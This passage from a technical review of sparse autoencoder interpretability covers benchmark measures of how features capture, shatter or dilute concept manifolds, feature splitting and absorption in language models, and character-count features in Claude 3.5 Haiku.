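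Combining shapes creates another obstacle. Four shapes from the benchmark have about ten dimensions in total, so applying the same condition to the whole mixture would require all cosines to be below 1/19, or about 0.053. No dictionary of 512 directions in 128 dimensions can meet this requirement, because at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.077 or more.

The theorem also allows negative coefficients, but those of a sparse autoencoder can't be negative. It therefore needs at least three features to reconstruct a circle around the origin, although the circle's embedding dimension is two. Strictly speaking, a sparse autoencoder can't capture a centred circle, but a fixed group of three or four broad features comes close to what the definition is meant to describe.

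### Three measures with known shapes

**Restricted R-squared** tests for capture by measuring how well a few features reconstruct one shape from the mixtures. For each shape, Bhalla and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. Encode one million new mixtures and keep those that contain the shape, which are about 83,000.
2. Find the decoder direction that explains the most variance in the shape's true contribution, remove the part it explains, and repeat until *n* directions are selected.
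3. Set the activity of all other features to zero and decode what remains.
4. Compare the result with the true contribution:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \hat m_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \bar m \rVert^2}$$

Here *m*ⱼ is the shape's true contribution to mixture *j*, *m̂*ⱼ is its reconstruction from the selected features, and *m̄* is the average true contribution. A value near 1 when *n* equals the embedding dimension indicates capture. This value can't be calculated for a language model's activations because nobody knows a concept's true contribution to them.

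The selection step can underrate a good code. For example, four features that point north, east, south and west from the centre of a circle together reconstruct the circle perfectly. But once the procedure selects north and east, their directions span the plane, so no variance remains that would lead it to select south or west. Each of the two selected features is inactive on the opposite half of the circle, so the restricted R-squared is only 0.5.

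To measure **support size**, Bhalla and colleagues discard each feature's activations below the 10th percentile of its nonzero values. They then count the features that still fire on at least 10% of the shape's points and at least 30 points.

To compute **receptive field spread**, Bhalla and colleagues take each feature in the support and average the distance between pairs of points where it fires. They then divide the median of these averages by the average distance between pairs of points on the whole shape. A value near 0 means features fire on tight clusters of points, and a value near 1 means they fire all over the shape.

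The table applies the last two measures to four idealised codes for a circle, without the step that discards weak activity.

| Code | Features active at once | Support size | Receptive field spread | Closest regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 features, each active on 180° | 2 | 4 | 0.73 | Capture |
| 8 features, each active on 45° | 1 | 8 | 0.20 | Shattering |
| 24 features, each active on 120° | 8 | 24 | 0.52 | Dilution |
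| 24 features, each active on 15° | 1 | 0 | Undefined | Shattering |

In capture, the support is small and the receptive fields are wide. In shattering, the support is larger and the fields are narrow. In dilution, many features have wide, overlapping fields.

The last row shows a weakness of the 10% rule. Each of the 24 narrow features fires on only 4% of the circle, so none counts, and a finely shattered circle appears to have no features. With weak activity discarded, this happens whenever ten or more features divide a shape equally. The benchmark has about 11 features per shape, so the rule could affect its results. A tuning curve would reveal all 24 features.

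### What changes as the budget rises

Bhalla and colleagues found that the same type of autoencoder, trained on the same shapes, moved through three regimes as the number of active features increased. Each mixture contains four shapes, so dividing the number of active features by four gives the average per shape.

| Budget | Active features per shape | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | Unrelated shapes share features |
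| 4 | 1 | Restricted R-squared is near its peak |
| 8–16 | 2–4 | Features group most clearly by shape |
| 25 | 6.25 | Many redundant features fire at each point |

At the lowest budgets, features are broadly shared across shapes, and the paper describes the shapes as "shattered across unrelated groups". This differs from the paper's formal definition, in which each feature covers its own region of one shape. A feature that responds to parts of a circle, a torus and a helix has mixed selectivity, and its receptive field on any one of them may be wide. With three active features and four shapes, some sharing is hard to avoid unless the code omits a shape. Elsewhere the paper calls this low-budget regime "tiling", so the labels in its figures don't reliably describe what the features do.

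At mid-range budgets, a compact set of features spans each shape's space, which the paper calls capture. High budgets lead to dilution, where many features fire at each point and become less specific. Support size and receptive field spread, averaged over all shape types, track this change.

The best budget depends on the measure. Restricted R-squared peaks at a budget of about 4 active features. Bhalla and colleagues also grouped features by their firing patterns, using an Ising model that estimates direct links between pairs of features. Those groups matched the shapes most clearly at budgets of about 8 to 16.

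The higher range fits the geometry better. The embedding dimensions of all 48 shapes add up to 126, so four random shapes have 10.5 dimensions on average. A code with four active features has about one per shape and can't reproduce both coordinates of a circle at most points. Restricted R-squared may still peak with four active features because larger budgets spread the activity over more features, which leaves less for any selected few. Its peak therefore shows the budget at which a few features reconstruct the shapes best, but even then they may do so poorly.

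A shortage of features can't explain the three regimes. With two features per dimension, as in the plateau that Michaud and colleagues found, all 48 shapes would need 252 features, about half the dictionary. The rest are available to divide the shapes more finely.

### From synthetic shapes to language models

Because the shapes stay the same while the budget changes, the benchmark shows that an autoencoder's settings can determine whether it captures or dilutes a shape. Tuning curves that divide a concept are therefore weak evidence that the network itself divides it. Researchers can also test a measure on the benchmark before relying on it, as with the 10% rule.

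The benchmark can't show that a language model's concepts are shapes of this kind. Bhalla and colleagues present the sum of shapes as a working model, and Fel and colleagues, who reuse it, call it a hypothesis. The benchmark's points are spread across each whole shape, whereas Gupta and colleagues found separate clusters for the days of the week in Llama. An autoencoder trained on such clusters could have one feature per day without having split up a continuous shape.

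The benchmark also leaves out the competition in the allocation model. Every shape appears equally often, so no rare concepts lose features to common ones. The shapes appear independently of each other, while concepts in text often occur together. Their dimensions add up to slightly less than the 128 available, so the shapes could all have had separate directions. They overlap only because their orientations are random, whereas superposition results from having too few dimensions.

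*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) criticises common synthetic tests more broadly, as too small, unstandardised and unrealistic to be meaningful. Its own benchmark is much larger and includes correlated and hierarchical concepts. The benchmark reproduces several problems that researchers had seen with language models, such as good reconstruction from features that match the true concepts poorly. This makes it more credible for comparing types of autoencoder, but doesn't establish that real concepts have the same structure as the synthetic ones.

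Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, compared synthetic and real activations directly. They trained autoencoders on 150 synthetic manifolds, varying intrinsic dimension and curvature separately. Intrinsic dimension governed how quickly reconstruction improved as the dictionary grew, and curvature governed the error that remained at the largest dictionary size.

They then analysed 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The geometry of a layer's activations predicted how quickly larger dictionaries reduced reconstruction error in that layer, including variation that depth alone did not reliably explain. This supports the idea that the shape of the data affects how much a larger dictionary helps. But the measurements cover reconstruction error across whole layers, so they don't show whether the features for a single concept,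 such as the year, capture, shatter or dilute it.

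## Name position, first letters and grammatical number: concepts with a few discrete values

A dictionary can divide a circle into ever shorter arcs, but English grammatical number has only two values and a word can start with only one of 26 letters. The finest division of such a concept is one feature per value. If a dictionary has more features than values for the concept, the features either differ in something other than the value or are redundant. Like dog breeds, these values have no useful order, so the relevant measurements are how many values a feature responds to and how many of the inputs at each value activate it.

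### The first reports of feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same one-layer language model. One of their examples was base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64 text, and their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters in the strings and another mainly to digits. The researchers couldn't tell what the third responded to until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text in ASCII, a standard code for English characters.

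This family fits the usual interpretation of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has features for more specific concepts. It also shows that a feature can have a clear meaning that is hard to spot.

### A binary attribute in many pieces

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" should end with "Mary". In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like this. One attribute they labeled was name position, which is whether the name that occurs only once comes first or second in the opening clause.

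They first used the labels to build a dictionary with one feature for each value of each attribute. Its reconstructions preserved the model's performance on the task, and editing its features changed the model's answers as intended, so two features were enough for name position. But sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of sentence spread name position over ten or more features. Each of these features was active on a small, mostly separate set of examples. The researchers found no clear meaning in these sets and call the result over-splitting.

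The tuning curves of such features can look ideal, with activity at one position and none at the other, but their low firing rates show that each feature covers only some of the examples at its position. If ten features divide the "first" examples equally, each is active on only 10% of them.

Makelov and colleagues scored features by F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of a feature's active inputs that have the value, and recall is the share of inputs with the value on which the feature is active:

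$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Each of the ten features has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18.

Over-splitting can be reproduced with a toy mixture of two Gaussians, which are round clouds of random points. The only structure in this data is which cloud a point belongs to, so the ideal dictionary has two features. An autoencoder with many features still reached a lower loss than the ideal two-feature dictionary.

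A simplified cloud shows how this can happen. Suppose it contains only the points (4, 1) and (4, −1), where the second coordinate is noise. A single feature along the first axis has an activity of 4 on both points and leaves a squared error of 1 on each. Two features, each aligned with one of the points, leave no error but need an activity of 4.12. The split thus lowers the error by 1 and raises the penalty by only 0.12λ, so it lowers the loss for any λ up to about 8. At λ = 8, the penalty would switch the single feature off anyway. A real cloud has noise in many directions, so further features can keep lowering the loss by fitting more of the noise.

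The name-position features may have a meaning that the researchers missed, just as they might have missed the meaning of the third base64 feature. But the toy features split even though the data contains no finer concept for them to represent, so a split alone is not enough evidence of one. Better evidence would be a description of each feature that predicts its activity on new inputs, as "base64 that encodes ASCII text" does.

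Makelov and colleagues also found that when two attributes both mattered for the task, the autoencoders tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. A model may therefore be using a concept even if no feature is tuned to it.

### Gaps in the curve of a general feature

The pieces of a split can also be very unequal. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied how Google's language model Gemma 2 2B represents the first letters of words in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3, one feature was active on most words that start with S but not on "short". A second feature was active on "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

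They trained a linear probe to test whether the second feature also carried the first letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates S words from other words. The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short", so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

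Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. When the researchers first removed the S direction from the "short" feature, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. For this word, the "short" feature had taken over the role of the general S feature, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

A tuning curve over the 26 letters would barely show the gaps. If the general feature has an activity of 10 on 95 of 100 S words and zero on the other five, its average at S is 9.5. Top examples won't show the gaps either, so the researcher has to plot the individual words to see them.

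Absorption lowers the L1 penalty whenever one concept always comes with another. Let *u* be the direction for "starts with S" and *v* the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The activation for "short" is then *u* + *v*, and for other S words it is *u*. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of autoencoders with a parameter δ, which runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption:

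| | General feature | "Short" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | *u* − δ*v* | *v* |
| Decoder direction | *u* | *v* + δ*u* |
| Activity on "short" | 1 − δ | 1 |
| Activity on other S words | 1 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If "short" makes up a share *p* of the inputs and other S words a share *q*, the average total activity is

$$p(2 - \delta) + q$$

The penalty falls steadily as δ rises, so it is lowest at full absorption. This proof assumes that the "short" feature's decoder direction can grow longer than one. If the length stays fixed at one, the feature's activity has to rise to √(1 + δ²). Total activity on "short" then falls from 2 to 1.41 at full absorption, rather than to 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty.

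They also trained autoencoders on artificial data with four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one direction occurred only alongside a more common one, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution. Absorption therefore doesn't require a curved concept manifold or a shortage of features.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general concept varied in strength, its feature usually stayed active alongside the specific one, but the general feature's activity fell from 1.00 to 0.22. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the activity fell only to 0.67. Partial absorption appears as a dip in a tuning curve, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the model associates a word less strongly with its first letter.

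### Detecting splits and absorption with probes

Chanin and colleagues detect both faults with sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to *k* features. They first train a classifier on all the features with an L1 penalty, then train a new one on only the *k* features with the largest weights. If allowing one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of a split.

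For the letter L in one layer-0 dictionary, using two features instead of one clearly raised F1. One feature was active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". The two features therefore split L by a second, easily recognizable variable, capitalization. For N, adding a second feature made little difference.

Because of the F1 threshold, the method can undercount the features when a value is split among many of them. If ten features divide a value equally with perfect precision, even the tenth raises F1 by 0.05, so the method counts all ten. If 40 features divide it equally, the thirteenth adds slightly less than 0.03, so the count stops at 12.

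To measure absorption, they look for words that the selected features miss:

1. Find the features that make up the split, such as the two for L.
2. List the words on which all of these features are silent but which the full linear probe classifies correctly.
3. Estimate how much removing each of the other features would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

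The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly.

The test depends mostly on the effect of removing the feature, because the cosine threshold is low. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, and about one random direction in nine would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. Requiring an effect from removal also restricts the test to roughly the first 17 layers of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers the model has already copied the first letter to the token where it gives its answer.

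Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per input. They think their measured rate is an underestimate because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed role.

No single feature identified first letters as well as the linear probe. Features in the sparsest autoencoders had high precision but low recall, and the reverse was true in the least sparse ones. A researcher who measures only precision would therefore rate features from the sparsest autoencoders highly and overlook the words they miss.

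### Splitting and absorption as sets

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes these faults in terms of sets. A concept is the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature corresponds to the set of inputs on which it is active. A feature detects a concept if its set contains the entire concept, and separates the concept if the two sets are equal.

Let *C* be a concept and *N*₁ and *N*₂ the sets for two features. In a simple case of splitting, neither set contains all of *C*, but together they make it up:

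$$C = N_1 \cup N_2$$

Absorption involves a narrower concept *D* inside *C*. The general feature covers everything in *C* except *D*, and the specific feature covers *D*:

$$N_1 = C \setminus D, \qquad N_2 = D$$

Take the four words "snake", "sun", "short" and "dog", and let *C* be the three that start with S.

| Pattern | *N*₁ | *N*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| General and specific feature | snake, sun, short | short |
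| Redundancy | snake, sun, short | snake, sun, short |
| Absorption by a "short" feature | snake, sun | short |
| Splitting into nouns and adjectives | snake, sun | short |

Absorption and this split give identical sets, so more words are needed to tell them apart. For example, "small" would activate the second feature if the features separate nouns from adjectives, but the first feature if the second responds only to "short".

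In both cases, neither feature detects *C*. The paper also considers groups of features, but it represents a group by the inputs on which all its members are active. This intersection helps when each feature is too broad. Here it is empty because *C* is split between the two features, and recovering *C* requires the union of the inputs on which each is active.

Sets also leave out how strongly a feature responds. Under partial absorption, the general feature's activity on "short" may be only 0.22, but "short" still belongs to *N*₁, so the feature appears to separate *C* perfectly.

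### Near-identical features for plural nouns

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked for features that distinguish singular from plural, mainly in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, such as "man" or "men". They kept features whose values barely overlapped between the two versions, then changed those values to see whether the model switched between singular and plural verbs.

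Nearly all the noun features they found activated strongly on plurals and weakly on singulars. They found only one feature for singular nouns in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A coverage plot would therefore show several features at "plural" and almost none at "singular", although the models distinguish the two. Because there are only two values, the lack of an active plural feature is enough to signal the singular.

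Some of the plural features in Pythia divided nouns by meaning. One responded most to nouns for people and organizations, another to nouns for objects such as lamps and buckets, and a third to words connected with art, religion and communication. In one set of sentences, eight features in the dictionary for Pythia's input layer affected the verb, compared with three for Gemma and two for Llama. Gemma and Llama are larger models and their dictionaries had more features, so a larger dictionary doesn't always mean more splitting, at least across different models.

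Other features seemed to be duplicates. Two plural-noun features in Pythia's first layer had almost the same effects on all later features. Two last-layer features that promote plural verbs were active together in every context tested. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect the autoencoders had split single features for no good reason.

The sparsity arguments for splitting don't explain such pairs, because two features that are always active together use up two places in a TopK code.

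The features may also look like duplicates only because of how the study measures activity. It measures a feature's value as the projection of the activation onto the feature's decoder direction, which can be negative, rather than as the feature's activity in the sparse code. Two features with nearly parallel decoder directions then have similar values on every input, even if the encoder never activates both at once. The determiner features in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* had similar directions but were mostly active on different inputs, so they could look like duplicates by this measure. Counting how often both features are active in the sparse code would settle the question.

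Apparent differences can be misleading too. A quick search based on gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change, found three plural-noun features for one type of sentence but only one of the three for another type. When the researchers changed the values by a realistic amount, the other two features also had strong effects in the second type of sentence.

### Training methods aimed at these faults

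Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside the full one, already discourage absorption. If the general S feature belongs to a smaller dictionary and the "short" feature doesn't, the smaller dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without the specific feature, so the general feature needs to stay active on that word.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, instead add a penalty that compares features across a batch of inputs. Let *Z*ᵢ be the list of feature *i*'s activities on the batch, *j*(*i*) the feature whose decoder direction is closest to that of *i*, and ρᵢ the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative. For *n* features, the penalty is

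$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2 \right)$$

Suppose a concept appears in 100 inputs with strength 1. A single feature active on all of them has a norm of 10. If two features cover 50 inputs each, their norms add up to 14.1. The L1 penalty is 100 in both cases, but the new penalty is lower for the single feature. Because of the factor ρ², the new penalty doesn't affect features with perpendicular directions. But it doesn't distinguish meaningless splits from useful ones if the directions are equally close, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct concepts with moderately similar directions.

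They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five runs per method. The comparison included OrtSAE, which penalizes similar decoder directions regardless of the features' activity. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals. The last column measures how well the model's output is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, where 1 is perfect.

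| Method | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.9615 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.9628 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without worsening the output score. Matryoshka had an even lower absorption rate, with slightly worse output quality, although Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the best method on absorption in this comparison.

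The evidence on splitting is much weaker. Across 26 letters, 1.10 features per letter is about 28.5 features and 1.04 is about 27, and the confidence intervals overlap. On Qwen3-8B, all four methods had 29 features. By this count, first letters are split very little to begin with, so the benchmark doesn't show whether C²R would prevent over-splitting of an attribute like name position.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Features can have a parent, and the autoencoder sets a child's activity to zero whenever its parent is inactive. If the general S feature is the parent of the "short" feature, the S feature can no longer be inactive on "short" while the "short" feature is active. Training also requires the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the input without the lower ones, and periodically moves unused features to parents that need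 more children.

On GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 features, Tree SAE had less splitting and absorption than TopK and about as much as Matryoshka. The absorption score may somewhat understate absorption in Tree SAE, because a child feature can be active when its parent is only barely active, and the score doesn't count partial absorption.

The study also shows why joint activity isn't enough to identify a parent and child. One feature responded to time words such as "today" and "morning". Judged by joint activity alone, its children included a feature for Monday but also one for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was weakly active on those words too. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with a linear probe for the child's concept. More of Tree SAE's pairs passed this test than the other methods'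 pairs.

Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time. Cao and colleagues infer that the children represent different aspects of the parent, but the meaningless fragments of an over-split attribute are also mostly active on separate inputs. Their examples, such as a general feature with separate children for company names, are better evidence that the divisions are meaningful, though they cover only a few trees. The rigid structure also results in more features that are never active than other autoencoders have.

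## Characters in a line of text in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues reported that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, dictionaries of three sizes divided the number of characters since the last line break in much the same way. Different dictionaries could have divided this count in very different ways, because it has many more values than first letters or grammatical number, and the values are ordered.

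### The task

Source code, old emails and many other documents keep their lines within a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the width, and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these directly, because each token is given to the model as a number that carries no information about the token's length.

One of the study's prompts has a line width of 50 characters and ends with "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. A space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the line has to break before the word. In a matching prompt about element 50, a space and "tin" bring the line to 46, so the word fits. When the researchers rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted line breaks with high probability by the third line at every width.

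A linear readout of the activations after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in character count. The researchers found features that each respond to a limited range of counts, rather than a single feature whose activity rises steadily along the line.

### Ten features from a crosscoder

The features come from the ten-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Each feature has one activity but a separate decoder direction for each layer. The loss is

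$$L = \sum_l \lVert a^l - \hat a^l \rVert_2^2 + \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^l \rVert_2$$

where *a*ˡ is the activation vector at layer *l*, *â*ˡ is its reconstruction, *f*ᵢ is the activity of feature *i* and *d*ᵢˡ is that feature's decoder direction at layer *l*. The directions can have different lengths, so a feature can contribute strongly to one layer and hardly at all to another.

Gurnee and colleagues used a "weakly causal" crosscoder, in which each feature's encoder reads one layer and its decoder reconstructs that layer and all later ones. A feature's activity therefore depends on a single layer, as in a sparse autoencoder, and its tuning curve can be interpreted the same way. However, a crosscoder can use one set of count features for ten layers, whereas separate autoencoders might learn a set for each. Lindsey and colleagues report informally that crosscoder features that peak in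 one layer resemble those of a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer.

The search for count features began with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features excite and inhibit one another on a single prompt. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, two features were active on the word "called". One seemed to respond to counts of 35 to 55 characters and the other to counts of 45 to 65. These ranges are rough, since the word ends at character 42 and the second feature was already active there.

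The researchers then averaged each feature's activation at each character count and found ten features whose ranges follow one another along the line and widen as the count rises. Two or three of them are active at any count, so over the 150 counts, each feature covers 30 to 45 counts on average.

Gurnee and colleagues had not seen this pattern in the top examples. They had seen dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could tell what the features did only after testing them on the rewrapped text.

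### Rebuilding 150 averages from ten features

To see what the ten features represent together, the researchers averaged the layer-2 activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form a helix-like curve when plotted on the first three components and a more complicated twist on the next three.

They then reconstructed each activation from the ten features alone and averaged the reconstructions by count. The resulting curve followed the original closely, with mild kinks near the features' decoder directions.

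Geometry can explain the kinks. Two decoder directions span a plane, and the reconstruction stays in that plane while only those two features are active. Near a feature's preferred count, its neighbor on one side becomes inactive and its neighbor on the other side becomes active, so the reconstruction turns abruptly and continues in a new plane, whereas the original curve bends continuously. The turn is less abrupt if a third feature is active.

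The 95% applies to averages, which leave out most of the differences between tokens. Individual activations give a less precise count. Classifiers trained to identify the exact count after layer 1 had a typical error of five characters.

Ten directions in six dimensions can't all be perpendicular to each other. Neighboring count features have similar decoder directions. As the counts move apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They explain it as the result of fitting a highly curved path into a few dimensions.

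A circle shows the same effect. Suppose each point on it has five coordinates, a constant and the first two harmonics, all with equal weight. The cosine similarity between two points separated by an angle δ is then

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\,(1 + 2\cos\delta + 2\cos 2\delta)$$

The cosine falls from 1 to zero at 72 degrees and to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. A positive cosine between two count features therefore doesn't prove that they respond to nearby counts.

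### Three dictionary sizes

In three dictionaries of different sizes, the count features had very similar curves, including the gradual widening, and fairly consistent decoder directions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this division is "in some sense canonical". They also present this consistency as evidence that the ever finer tiling Michaud and colleagues warned about doesn't happen here.

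*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses "canonical" more strictly, to describe a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into smaller ones. Similar curves in three dictionaries are evidence mainly that the division is unique.

The division might not have recurred. Bhalla and colleagues argue that several tilings can represent the same manifold equally well, so different training runs may produce different ones. For example, if features are evenly spaced on a circle, rotating all their preferred angles by ten degrees gives an equally good reconstruction. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a line of text anchors the features because it has a fixed starting point. The first feature has to cover the lowest counts, which limits where the second can go, and so on. If so, dictionaries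 should agree less on circular concepts, such as the angle of a curve.

The training loss may also affect how reliably the count features recur across training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied features that jointly reconstruct the single direction along which a layer's activations vary most. In TopK autoencoders for ten language models, at most 2.6% of these features had a close match in another training run. TopK doesn't penalize total activity, so many combinations of features can reconstruct that direction equally well. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of the 50 most important features with a match from 6% to 95%. One direction is a simpler case than a curve of 150 counts, but the result suggests that the count features might recur less reliably under plain TopK than under the crosscoder loss above, which does penalize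 activity.

The same model also has a less orderly family of features for the length of a single token. They respond to short, medium or long words, but on some common tokens none of them is active. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that features for those particular tokens absorb the length features.

### A split that character count hides

The three features that split the range from about 20 to 45 characters include one that prefers wide lines and one that prefers positions close to the line's end. These two preferences are hard to tell apart, because

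$$\text{characters remaining} = \text{line width} - \text{character count}$$

At character 30, a line of width 35 has 5 characters remaining and a line of width 150 has 120. At any single count, a feature that responds to wide lines therefore looks the same as one that responds far from the end of the line. Plotting activity against both count and width distinguishes them. A feature that responds to lines at least 100 characters wide has the same cutoff at every count, while one that responds within ten characters of the end responds at widths of 30 to 40 at character 30 and 45 to 55 at character 45.

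A curve plotted against count alone hides this split, and it can also suggest a preference that doesn't exist. Suppose a feature responds within ten characters of the end of any line, whatever the count. If each width in the rewrapped text has equal weight, the feature is active on 12% of lines at character 30, because only three of the 25 widths that reach that far are 40 characters or less. The share is 43% at character 120 and 100% at character 140. The average curve rises steeply towards high counts and looks like the curve of a feature that responds to long lines.

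Leask and colleagues explain why a larger dictionary might combine two variables. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each color and each shape needs six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with one feature for each combination needs nine, but only one is active at a time, so the code is sparser. Similarly, ten ranges of counts and five ranges of widths take 15 features if the dictionary keeps them separate and 50 if it combines them.

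The ranges of counts could therefore stay the same across dictionary sizes while the number of features per range grows. This split is also easier to interpret than the fragments of name position that Makelov and colleagues found, because the model needs to represent how close the end of the line is.

### What the interventions changed

Gurnee and colleagues intervened on this representation in two ways to test whether the model uses it. They first removed the main principal components of the count averages from the activations at one early layer, and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count components made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

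The second test changed the count instead of removing it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the count is 42, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count *c*:

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here *a* is the original activation, and μ with a subscript is the average activation over all tokens whose character count is the subscript. The researchers made this change at three neighboring early layers and adjusted the preceding word, "also", to match. A space and "aluminum" take nine characters, so the word should fit at any count up to 41. Changing the count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the researchers changed only the six-dimensional part.

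These tests show that the model's line breaks depend on where an activation lies in this subspace, but not that the ten features are the right way to divide the subspace. A dictionary of 20 narrower features in the same six dimensions would fit the results equally well, because neither test changes one feature on its own.

A researcher could test the division itself by removing one feature's contribution and checking whether line breaks go wrong only at the counts it covers. The result would be hard to interpret because changing one feature can push an activation off the manifold, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. For example, activating a feature for 100 characters on a token at character 42 would mix two distant counts, which ordinary text probably never does.

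The model also seems to use the whole curve when it compares the character count with the line width. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, rotate the character-count curve until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Each of these heads then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is near its end. A single head responds similarly to 5 and 17 characters remaining, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish the two, much as overlapping tuning curves resolve ambiguity for the cricket.

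Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar pair of aligned curves in Llama 3.1 70B when the model used the length of earlier strings of random characters to predict where the next one would end. They studied vectors inside attention heads, so their results support the geometry but not the division into ten features.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal test in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 5, three principal components accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the count averages. Removing them sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

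Todd and colleagues also trained two modified versions of the model, one to predict line breaks and the other to bring its count activations closer to an ideal helix. Their average errors were 4.6 and 7.3 characters, compared with 13.5 for the original. But when they copied just the helix coordinates from either version into the original model, its average error fell only to 12.9. The original model needs the count subspace, but imprecise positions along the helix apparently cause only a small part of its errors.

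### How selection could favor an orderly division

Gurnee and colleagues looked for smooth curves with large variance between counts, so they would have passed over less orderly features. The variance criterion alone favors broad features. Suppose a normalized curve has a height of 1 over *w* of the 150 counts and zero elsewhere. Its variance between counts is

$$\frac{w}{150}\left(1 - \frac{w}{150}\right)$$

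which is 0.16 for a feature that covers 30 counts and 0.02 for one that covers three. If a feature covers 30 counts but is active on only a tenth of the tokens there, its curve is a tenth as high and the variance falls to 0.0016. Narrow features and fragments of an over-split range would therefore rank far below broad ones.

This also weakens the comparison of dictionary sizes. If the largest dictionary contained the same broad features plus hundreds of narrow ones, and the researchers selected features in the same way each time, the plots could still look alike.

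The ten selected features nearly reconstruct the average curve, so any features the selection missed must add little to the averages or cancel one another out. Running the same test on all three dictionaries would show whether the broad features account for most of the curve in each.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the smooth curves. Noise rarely makes averages over many tokens rise and fall smoothly, and here it would have to do so at similar counts in three dictionaries.

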